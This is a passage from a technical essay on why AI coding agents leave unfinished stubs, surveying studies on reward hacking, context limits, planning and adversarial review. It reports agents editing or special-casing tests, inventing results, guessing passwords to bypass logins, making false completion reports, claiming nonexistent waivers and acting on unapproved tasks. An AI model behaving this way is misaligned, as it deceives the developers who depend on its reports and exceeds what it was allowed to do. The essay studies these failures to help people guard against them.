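Some experimental evidence suggests that repetition alone isn't enough. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the specification and a set of tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers tried three set-ups, one of which was based on Huntley's loop and had the agent improve the same program round after round. With Claude Code, all three scored almost perfectly on the visible tests and 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds did not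 reliably close this gap, and in the set-up based on Huntley's loop it grew late in the run.

The agents in this experiment worked to pass visible tests. The experiment does not show how well Huntley's planning prompt finds stubs, because the researchers did not vary the comparison with the specifications.

### How often agents game their tests

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, for example by altering the tests or writing special code for the tested cases. Agents were told to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were wrong.

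GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of the tasks based on real software projects when the researchers changed one expected value. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 percent and o3 in 49 percent. On short programming problems with one changed value, GPT-5 cheated in 2.9 percent. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 120 of the 696 altered tasks from real projects because their test files were broken (some did not compile, for instance), so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

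On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. In the larger projects, letting agents flag a faulty task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, though agents then did worse on the original tasks.

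Later models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of an Anthropic report, says Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 percent of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0 percent with a prompt that warned against it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0 percent of the time without the warning and 37.5 percent with it.

Most tasks that developers give to agents are possible, however. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that could be solved either honestly or by a shortcut. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model but handed in an empty file and invented results. It passed the automatic checks, much as the refund stub would. Models with rates near zero took more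 shortcuts when Thaman made the tasks harder.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were built on the same base model. After its initial training, V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of cases. This supports the training argument, but the two models also differ in other parts of their later training, and Thaman does not treat the comparison as a test of reinforcement learning alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against combining reward hacking rates from different tests.

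Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives figures from training on a large group of agentic coding tasks. The model was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06 percent of training attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier Claude models. All the models compared tried to cheat far more often, in roughly 20 to 28 percent of attempts. In 0.18 percent of attempts, the new model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done.

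The low rate of rewarded cheating does not show whether training rewards stubs, because Anthropic counted a case as cheating only when the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. A refund stub that passed a weak test would not count. The figure for false reports is a minimum, because the classifier flagged only clear cases.

The same system card gives stronger evidence that bad habits learned from flawed training tasks can spread to other tasks. Some tasks had the model operate a computer through its screen but left out the password it needed, and ended up rewarding it for guessing common passwords. When Anthropic tested its models on new tasks with the same obstacle, every model tried to get past the login in every run. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments either encouraged cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic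 removed them from future training until it could improve them. These tasks did not involve writing code, but they show that a leading company can reward the wrong behaviour by accident.

### Imitation and other causes

Huntley inferred the claim about Claude from watching it work, and the post gives no evidence about how Anthropic trained it. Recent models are also unlikely to be rewarded only for code that compiles, since Anthropic's 2026 account of coding tasks mentions hidden tests and reference solutions. The weaker claim that incomplete code can pass some tests is easier to defend.

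Models may also have learned to write stubs by imitation. Human programmers leave many TODOs in their code, so a model that learned to predict that code would sometimes write a function with a TODO inside, even if training had never rewarded it.

Imitation and rewards from weak tests would probably produce somewhat different stubs. Tests ignore comments, so they give a model no reason to add "TODO: call payment provider", and imitation explains that comment better. Rewards from weak tests are a better explanation for a bare `return "ok"`, especially when the agent could have written the real function. If a grader also read the code and marked down visible placeholders, training might teach the model to omit the comment but still leave the function unimplemented.

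Imitation can also introduce a behaviour that rewards then make common. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 1 percent of the worked examples given to a model contained cheating, yet this prepared it to cheat on a large scale in later reinforcement learning. Something similar could happen with TODOs copied from human code.

Some unfinished work may come from lack of skill. In *SpecBench*, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately and the features failed when a task combined them. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* the more capable models generally cheated more. This difference makes sense if *SpecBench* mostly measures failure to build a difficult program and *ImpossibleBench*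 mostly measures willingness to get around a test.

Adding visible tests of how features work together gave mixed results in *SpecBench*. It cut the gap for the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. For a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

A developer who keeps whichever version passes the most tests can end up with code that only looks finished, even if training never taught the agent to write it. In an earlier compiler run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of those and none of the hidden ones. The model had not changed between the two programs, but the search software kept the second because it scored higher.

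## The view that agents run out of working memory

Many engineers who build harnesses for long runs blame unfinished work on the context window. They think the agent could write every part of the program, but on a long task it either runs out of room and loses track of what remains, or stops early because space seems to be running out. So they divide the work among several sessions and keep a written record that each new session can read.

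Agents do process a lot of text, which is counted in tokens (words or parts of words). According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a benchmark of real software tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, much of it probably repeated, since the harness resends the session with every query. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds the same basic loop in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents, so they all face this problem.

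A model can also do worse long before its window is full, which researchers call context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reports that accuracy fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the text grew longer, even though the text still contained all the relevant information. That range is too wide to predict much about a particular coding task. *AutoCompact* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a coding agent trained to decide when to compact its context. The agent passed fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its requests to compact. The longer context probably hurt its performance, but the agent may also have done worse because training had accustomed it to working from its own summaries.

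### Half-built features and premature completion

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes what went wrong when Claude had to build a large web application, such as a copy of the claude.ai website, from a short request. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written code with no explanation, so it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic program to work again.

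Another failure came later in a project, when some features already worked. An agent starting a new session would see the progress and declare the job done.

Both could happen in the online shop. Suppose the first session builds the refund page, writes `refund` as a stub and plans to connect the payment provider last, but runs out of space before it gets there. The second session finds a good-looking page, a function that returns "ok" and tests that pass. If the first session left a TODO comment, the second may finish the job. Otherwise, nothing in the code shows that the provider is still missing, and the second session may report that refunds work. Neither session did anything unreasonable, and this could happen even if training never rewarded stubs.

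### Context anxiety

An agent may also stop because it appears to be running out of working memory, called its context window. Cognition noticed this when it moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term that describes the behaviour and need not imply that the model feels anything.

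Sonnet 4.5 can track how much of its context window remains, but Cognition found that its estimates were consistently too low. Instructions not to finish early helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The model also behaved normally when Cognition enabled a window of a million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. Since 200,000 tokens was also the standard limit, the early stops seem to have come from the model's low estimates rather than a real shortage of space. Cognition gives no figures for how often the early stops happened.

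*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar behaviour in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The researchers gave six models 270 puzzles that needed up to 4,095 moves, all within the models' token limits. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up and said it lacked the room to finish.

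Such failures made up 73.4 percent of all failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3 percent for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last figure is surprisingly low for the model that gave rise to the term. The puzzle may not trigger the behavior Cognition saw, because the model attempts it in one answer rather than over hours of tool use. The count also includes only explicit statements about lack of room, and an agent can cut its work short without making one.

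Models overestimated the tokens their answers had taken by about 24 percent when they complained about lack of room, and underestimated them by 19 percent when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when a model complained, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. The researchers argue that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they asked for each estimate only after the model had finished, so we can't tell from these figures whether the overestimate came before the decision to give up or after it.

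They also trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such complaints. On puzzles with five disks, which they had left out of the training, the rate of complaints fell from 28 to 12 percent and accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 percent. With seven disks, the rate fell from 63 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. The model evidently could not solve most of the harder puzzles, whether or not it complained.

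To discourage this behaviour, some harnesses now tell the model how they manage its context. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude may try to wrap up its work as it nears its context limit. It suggests a prompt explaining that the harness will compact the session automatically, so the model should save its progress and continue.

### What compaction and context resets lose

Compaction lets the same agent continue from a summary, whereas a context reset starts a new agent with an empty context window. The new agent learns about the project from its files and a written handoff.

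Compaction can lose details that are needed later. Suppose the shop's owner said at the start that any refund above 500 euros needs a manager's approval, but three hours later the summary reads only "Refund page done, order history next". The agent may then finish a refund feature that meets every requirement still in its context but lacks the approval step. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two members of Anthropic's staff, warn in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that summaries can also drift. In a long session the harness may summarise text that already contains an earlier summary, so errors and omissions can build up.

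*CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids such drift by discarding the previous summary each time and building a new block from the current context, with tool calls and their outputs truncated. As a result, any requirement preserved only in the old summary is lost.

The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* criticises the two usual rules. If the harness waits until the window is almost full, outdated and mistaken text has already influenced many steps. If it compacts at regular intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and delete information the agent still needs. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a real session in which the agent had found a way to do the task exactly as the user asked, but the first compaction came before it had built anything. A decision made at that stage may exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it from the code.

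Better instructions can reduce these losses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers to have the model preserve the user's constraints and decisions exactly, along with unfinished work and details such as names and numbers. The model may shorten its own reasoning much more. Developers can also keep the complete record outside the context window, as Anthropic does in its Managed Agents service. The harness can then retrieve earlier events after compaction, though something still has to prompt it to look for them.

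A context reset removes the accumulated text and the pressure of a nearly full window. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 needed resets to do well on long tasks, because context anxiety could persist after compaction. But a reset loses anything not written down, and it adds time, tokens and complexity. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes for itself without being told to, but performance fell when Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the model could not identify which missing details it would need.

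### Anthropic's November 2025 harness

Anthropic's November 2025 harness relies on context resets and a fixed form of handoff. The first session has a special prompt that makes it an initialiser. It doesn't try to build the application but prepares the project for later sessions:

1. It expands the user's request into a detailed list of features and marks every one as failing. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had over 200 entries.
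2. It writes `init.sh`, a script that starts the program, and `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session has done.
3. It saves these files in Git, a tool that records the history of a project. Each saved step is called a commit.

Every later session is a coding agent that follows the same routine, which Prabaker and Wilson set out in six steps:

1. Find the working folder and read the progress file.
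2. Run the start-up script and check that the basic program still works.
3. Choose one feature that does not yet pass.
4. Build the feature and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and change the feature's status to passing, leaving the rest of its entry alone.
6. If any features still fail, hand over to a new session with an empty context window.

An entry for the shop might look like this:

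```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Staff can refund part of an order",
  "steps": [
    "Open a paid order",
    "Enter 20 euros and press the refund button",
    "Check that the page shows the refund",
    "Check that the provider's records show 20 euros going back"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The harness addresses each of the failures described above. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of space halfway through one. If it does, the next session can use the log and the commits to find where to resume. An agent that finds a working program can't reasonably conclude that the project is finished while the list still has 150 failing features. The agent also has less reason to hurry, because each session starts with an empty context window.

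The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's team found that its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text notes. An agent can still delete an entry or change its steps. The agent that built a feature also decides whether it passes, so without the last step in the example, it could mark the refund stub as passing.

Wilson notes that the initialiser could also force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions by listing hundreds of features.

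Anthropic's current prompting guide still recommends much of this routine, including a different prompt for the first context window, a structured file of tests, a start-up script and progress notes. It also suggests considering a fresh start instead of compaction, because recent Claude models are very good at working out a project's state from its files. Prabaker and Wilson are more cautious and advise developers to compare fresh sessions with one continuous session on their own tasks.

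### Unfinished work with memory to spare

Later Claude models allowed a test of part of this view. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, context anxiety had largely disappeared, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. In the talk, Prabaker says the change came with Opus 4.6. By both accounts, Opus 4.6 no longer had the problem, but it still left stubs.

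In March 2026 Anthropic described how Opus 4.6 built a music production program that runs in a browser. The builder worked coherently for over two hours without having to divide the project into stages. A separate reviewing agent then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification explicitly called for it. In the next round it reported that audio recording was still a stub. The record button switched on and off, but the program captured no sound from the microphone.

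Simple forgetting is an unlikely cause. The session used compaction, which could have removed these requirements from the builder's context, but Prabaker and Wilson explain that their harness regularly put the original specification back into the builder's sessions.

Agents also leave gaps in tasks that easily fit in their context window. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, all the files would have fit in the window of the agents that skipped some. Tang and colleagues traced few of the developers' objections to the agent losing track of the conversation, though memory may matter more in long unsupervised runs than in sessions where a developer is present to object.

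Newer models still sometimes stop early in long sessions. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session or trims its own work, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown.

On complex tasks, Fable 5.1 may end its turn by announcing the next step instead of taking it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic suggests instructing the model not to stop just because a session is long, but much of the instruction's effect comes from its opening statement that the user is not watching. Since that statement doesn't enlarge the context window, these stops seem to happen largely because the model treats an unsupervised run as a conversation in which someone will reply.

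## The view that the task was never fully specified, and the use of adversarial planning

When a request leaves something open, an agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it can either wait until morning or guess. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), agents often fill such gaps with their own assumptions and return code that appears to answer the request.

Some engineers attribute unfinished work to an incomplete request. In their view, the agent did the task as it understood it, and nobody had told it about the missing part. Before the agent writes any code, they have it question the user, write down the answers and draft a plan. A second session then looks for what the plan leaves out.

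Suppose the shop's owner had typed only "Add refunds to the order page". That request doesn't specify who may issue a refund, whether staff can refund part of an order, how long after a purchase refunds are allowed, or what happens if the payment provider doesn't respond. An agent could let every employee refund any amount and meet the request without giving the owner what they wanted.

Vagueness explains this kind of gap well, but not the stub, because anyone who reads "refund" would understand that money has to be returned. Among the complaints Tang and colleagues studied, unclear instructions were also a less common cause than failure to follow clear ones.

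### What agents do not ask

*SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, measures how much missing requirements matter. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder with some of the material. A second model plays the client. It has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks, and a third model checks each answer before the agent receives it.

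The agent may ask any number of questions and decides when to stop, after which it gets no more help. One copy of the agent then builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test for the task to count as done. Another copy answers roughly five questions per task about what the client wanted, to test whether the agent understood the requirements.

The researchers gave two of the nine models the same tasks with less or more information:

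| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

The first row makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the tests depend on details such as the format of the input, which the agent partly had to learn from the client. But the other two rows also differ a lot. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking its own questions and 25 when it had the complete requirements, so missing information accounts for about half of its failures. The proportion is similar for GLM-5.3 Flash.

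Agents also stopped asking questions too soon. By the time they said they were ready to build, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6 to 53.7 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 of the 100 tasks. Every model also failed to build some requirements that it had described correctly, and these made up 6.1 to 7.8 percent of all requirements.

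The experiment supports asking questions before coding rather than during it. Luna passed 49 percent of the tasks when it could ask only before coding, but 26 percent when it could keep asking while it coded. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39 percent to 13. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. They tested this only on these two models, the cheapest of the nine.

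An agent cannot find all of this information by reading the code. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about planning with agents. One had received a plan that could not work because of a network restriction described deep in another team's wiki. Another worked with constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

### A planning session for the refund feature

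Published procedures differ in detail, but a full session for the shop would run roughly like this:

1. The agent questions the owner. It learns that any member of staff may refund all or part of an order within 30 days, and that a manager must approve refunds above 500 euros.
2. It writes these answers up as a specification of what the feature must do.
3. It reads the project's code without changing anything and drafts a plan. The plan lists the files to change, the order of the work and the acceptance criteria for each stage.
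4. A critic, which is a reviewer with instructions to look for faults and omissions, attacks the plan in a separate session. This is called adversarial review.
5. The planning agent revises the plan and takes any open questions back to the owner.
6. The owner approves the plan or asks for changes.
7. The agent saves the plan in the project and builds one stage at a time. It checks each stage against its criteria before starting the next.

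The critic's objections and the resulting criteria might look like this:

| Draft plan | Critic's objection | Final criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The page confirms the refund | A function that only returns "ok" would pass | After a 20-euro refund, the provider's test system shows 20 euros going back |
| A refund cannot exceed the order total | Staff could refund 30 euros twice on an order of 49.90 euros | All refunds on an order together cannot exceed its total |
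| A manager approves refunds above 500 euros | Staff could split 600 euros into two refunds of 300 | The 500-euro limit applies to the total refunded on an order |
| Nothing about a provider that does not answer | A second click could pay the customer twice | A second click during a delay does not send a second refund |
| The provider accepts partial refunds | Nobody has checked this | Stage 1 sends a partial refund to the test system before any other work begins |

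The critic can point out that staff could split a refund, but only the owner can decide whether that matters. The planning agent should therefore ask the owner instead of choosing an answer itself.

Felder and colleagues' system, also called Waypoint, has a fixed format for such plans. For each assumption, the planning agent must point to evidence in the code, name an outside source, link to a later check, or mark the assumption as unsupported and describe what happens if it is wrong. Each stage ends with yes-or-no criteria. If a computer can check a criterion, the plan gives the command and the expected result. If only a person can judge it, as with the look of a page, the plan labels it as needing human review, and the agent may not mark it as met.

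### Planning tools and their critics

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent can read the project but not edit it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that enforces this by having the main agent hand the planning to a helper agent with no tools for writing to the project's files, so the helper cannot start coding early. An earlier version switched the main agent itself into a read-only state, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and got stuck. The helper's plan has seven parts: the goal, the context, files to change, files to create, steps, checks and risks.

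Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers to question the plan before they accept it. They should ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives Claude rejected. The plan is ready when an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. Engineers then save it as `plan.md`, and a later review compares the finished code with it.

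Specification kits apply the same idea across several documents. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 21 interviews, Reddit discussions and 266 active code repositories to study how people use these kits. In GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, the agent writes a specification, a technical plan or design, and a list of tasks before it writes code. Spec Kit starts a new numbered folder for each change. Kiro keeps three files for each feature, `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`, and updates them as the requirements change. Fission AI's OpenSpec keeps a current specification of each feature and a record of every past change. Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in over 73,000 public repositories, nearly all of them from 2025 or later.

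Some engineers add a critic to look for flaws in these documents. In the simplest version, described in aatt.pages.dev's *Write the Plan with One Agent, Break It with Another*, one Claude session writes the plan and another reviews it, and the two sessions share only the plan file.

Other tools use a critic from a different company than the main model, because two models from the same company are more likely to miss the same things. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic built into Copilot's command-line tool. When a Claude model leads the session, the critic may be a GPT model, and GitHub (2026) later added a Claude critic for sessions that a GPT model leads. Copilot uses the critic mainly after planning a larger change and skips it for small ones.

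zscole (2026), in *adversarial-spec*, goes further with an add-on for Claude Code. Claude drafts a specification, and models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI criticise it at the same time. Claude adds its own criticism, revises the draft and sends it round again until every model agrees. If a model agrees within the first two rounds, it must list the sections it has read and explain why it agrees. Agreement can also come at a price, since models may remove an unusual choice that the user made on purpose. An optional setting makes them quote whatever they want to remove and explain what harm it does.

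Two research teams have reported the results of using a critic in their own projects. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed the logs of nine Claude Code projects, including programs, books and their own paper. The user had to approve each document before the next stage could begin. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Their planning agent listed every point that a manual omitted or left ambiguous and suggested an answer, and a person made the decision.

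The procedures differ in what the critic receives and when the review ends:

| Procedure | What the critic receives | When the review ends |
|---|---|---|
| aatt.pages.dev | The plan file | After the revision, unless the critic found critical faults and must look again |
| GitHub | The plan, with permission to read the code | After one critique; the main agent decides what to change |
| zscole | The specification and any documents the user adds | When all models agree and the user accepts the result |
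| Abdo and Brom | The document, its template, the document it builds on and a fixed list of defects | After one review; the agent fixes blocking defects and passes the others to the user |
| Shafique and colleagues | The design and plan, the manual and a list of features | When the critic has no more objections |

In Abdo and Brom's projects, the first review found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. The most common defects were technical claims without proof, acceptance criteria that were a matter of opinion, and checks that nobody could run as written. However, Abdo and Brom had no independent way to tell which defects were real. The critic's instructions described a clean report as the normal outcome, but only 5 of 111 reports were clean, so the reports are a poor guide to when to stop reviewing.

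The main agent also did not always follow the rules for critics. Abdo and Brom wanted one review per document, but in three projects the main agent ordered 51 extra reviews. Thirty of these followed a report with no blocking defects and used about half of the critic's tokens, though six of the thirty found a blocking defect in the revised document. The critic was not always independent, either. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, the main agent added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed the earlier faults.

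### Experiments on planning

Few experiments isolate the effect of planning, and their results are mixed. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) gave agents partial instructions and left them to infer the rest from their surroundings. Adding a separate planning phase never raised the share of tasks they fully completed, which stayed at 3.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 21.9 to 17.2 percent for Kimi K3 and from 25.0 to 21.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The planning agent often stopped exploring too early, and the builder then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

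These agents had no client to question. Together with *SWE-Clar*, the result suggests that a client's answers help more than writing a plan. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) similarly found no consistent benefit from telling three GPT models to plan before coding. One measure of success rose by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points for all three, while another fell for two of them.

The largest controlled test, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), examined 21,120 attempts to fix reported bugs. It tested general working plans rather than plans for a particular feature. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. All four models solved fewer tasks without this plan. Leaving out one step generally did more harm than having no plan, partly because one model, DeepSeek-R1, began to produce faulty tool calls.

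Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the agent. In some tasks, the plan called for a test for the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty one and then kept changing its code to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug. The models were older or smaller, such as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3, and newer models may handle a poor plan better.

More elaborate systems show modest gains. *CodeSpec* (2026) uses executable specifications. On 200 feature requests, it reached a pass rate of 49.9 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for Claude Code using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It fully completed only five more requests than Claude Code (28 compared with 23), and its average cost was 16 cents, up from 10. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) came closer to testing the criticism of plans. It added steps that check each document against the actual project, and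 a judging model's scores rose by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. None of these experiments compares outcomes for the same plan with and without a hostile critic.

Planning also takes time and tokens. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found that working from specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct requests and took about twice as long, and the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". But a good specification can save tokens later. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that agents used 29.7 percent more tokens when the researchers replaced a full specification with a plain description of the problem. The researchers supplied the specifications, so this figure excludes the work of writing them.

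*Reviewing Claude Code's work* recommends reviewing the plan when the work would be slow or expensive to repeat, and otherwise reviewing only the result. For a refund feature, the cost of a mistake should also count, since an error can send out real money.

### Mistakes in the plan

An agent may faithfully follow a detailed plan that is wrong. The CURSED specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits a program's text into words and symbols, gave one keyword two conflicting definitions. Huntley overlooked the contradiction for a month, and it wasted a lot of time because every new session received it. He blamed the specification, not the agent.

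Tests may not reveal such a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. Suppose the refund plan states that the provider takes amounts in euros, when it takes cents. To refund 20 euros, the code sends "20" and the customer receives 20 cents. A test based on the same plan expects "20", so it passes.

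Defenders of planning reply that this is the critic's job. A critic can find a contradiction between two lines of a specification by reading closely, but it has to do research to find a wrong fact about the provider. The critic described by aatt.pages.dev had to verify claims for itself. It reviewed a plan to keep an agent away from the user's secret login keys with a rule that blocked the agent's file-reading tool. The critic looked up how the rule worked and found that an ordinary command could still print the keys. This is one engineer's anecdote, but it shows why a critic needs access to documentation as well as the plan.

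Planners can also avoid some errors by leaving technical detail out of the early documents. Spec Kit and OpenSpec both advise this, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6 percent of specifications contain such detail, often function names or software library versions. Users had reasons for adding it, such as the need to describe internal systems that the agent could not know about. But the names go out of date when somebody reorganises the code, even if the feature still does the same thing.

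Planning cannot find every gap in advance. Shafique and colleagues began with complete manuals, some of them long, and their critic kept going until it had no objections. Many important ambiguities still appeared only during coding, when features affected one another. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from short programming problems. It argues that advice on how to solve a problem can mislead the model that writes the code, and that a second model helps more by looking for bugs afterwards.

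A plan therefore has to change during the work, and Anthropic tells engineers to update `plan.md` whenever the code departs from it. But if the builder may edit the plan without asking, it can change the plan to match its unfinished work.

### Plans that nobody reads

The procedure depends on a person reading the plan before approving it. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or just approved them, and five had accepted plans that they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another had skipped a section when reading it would have saved half an hour later. A third had seen so many confirmation requests that pressing Enter had become automatic.

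Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that most people who used the kits read the specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. In the public repositories, automated programs wrote 68.5 percent of the comments on particular lines of a specification.

Shorter and better-organised plans may help. Waypoint shows the assumptions, decisions and criteria first and collapses the technical detail. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one feature with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to test it, and they felt more in control. They also spent longer on the review, though developers have more reason to read carefully in a study than at the end of a working day.

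The shop's owner could reasonably skip most of the plan and read just the five final criteria, which take a minute and contain the decisions only the owner can make. Agarwal and colleagues likewise suggest that people put effort into acceptance criteria before reading code line by line.

### Plans that the agent ignores

An agent can leave work unfinished even when a person has read and approved a sound plan, so vague requests do not explain every gap. Shafique and colleagues' plan for `less`, a program for reading long texts on the screen, correctly listed a scrolling mechanism that several options needed. The agent never built it, so the program accepted those options but they had no effect. Agents also skipped features by claiming that somebody had waived them, although the plan contained no waiver and nobody had approved one.

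Longer plans seem to make this worse. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents followed the structure of their own plans less closely as the plans grew longer. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 2,053 standing instructions developers had written for agents. In the changes the researchers checked, agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 percent. Standing instructions differ from plans, but an agent receives both as text it can disregard.

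The approval step can fail too. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, the agent asked whether to keep the original figures in a chapter or replace them. The authors gave an unclear answer, which the agent took as consent, and it added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The critic objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The agent edited the tasks and started work within two minutes, without asking the authors, who later made it undo the replacement.

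Reminders can reduce the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, all four models solved more tasks. Working in stages also helps, because the agent has fewer instructions to follow at once. Waypoint also tells the builder to attach evidence, such as the command's output, to each criterion that a computer can check, and to give a reason if it overrides a failed check. For the refund feature, the evidence would be the provider's record of the 20 euros, which a stub cannot produce.

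## The view that a builder cannot judge its own work, and the use of adversarial review sessions

In Waypoint, as in Anthropic's November 2025 harness, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Some engineers consider this the main mistake. They think an agent grades its own output too generously, so a different agent, or at least a different session, should judge it.

This view explains why a stub survives. The shop's agent could easily notice that the three-line `refund` function never contacts the payment provider, but it looks over its work, approves it and reports success. The view doesn't explain why an agent writes a stub. Weak training rewards, a full context window or a vague request could each be the cause.

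### How agents grade their own work

*Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by the Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes agents that confidently praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem is worst in visual design, where no test can determine quality, but Rajasekaran also saw agents judge their work poorly on tasks with checkable results.

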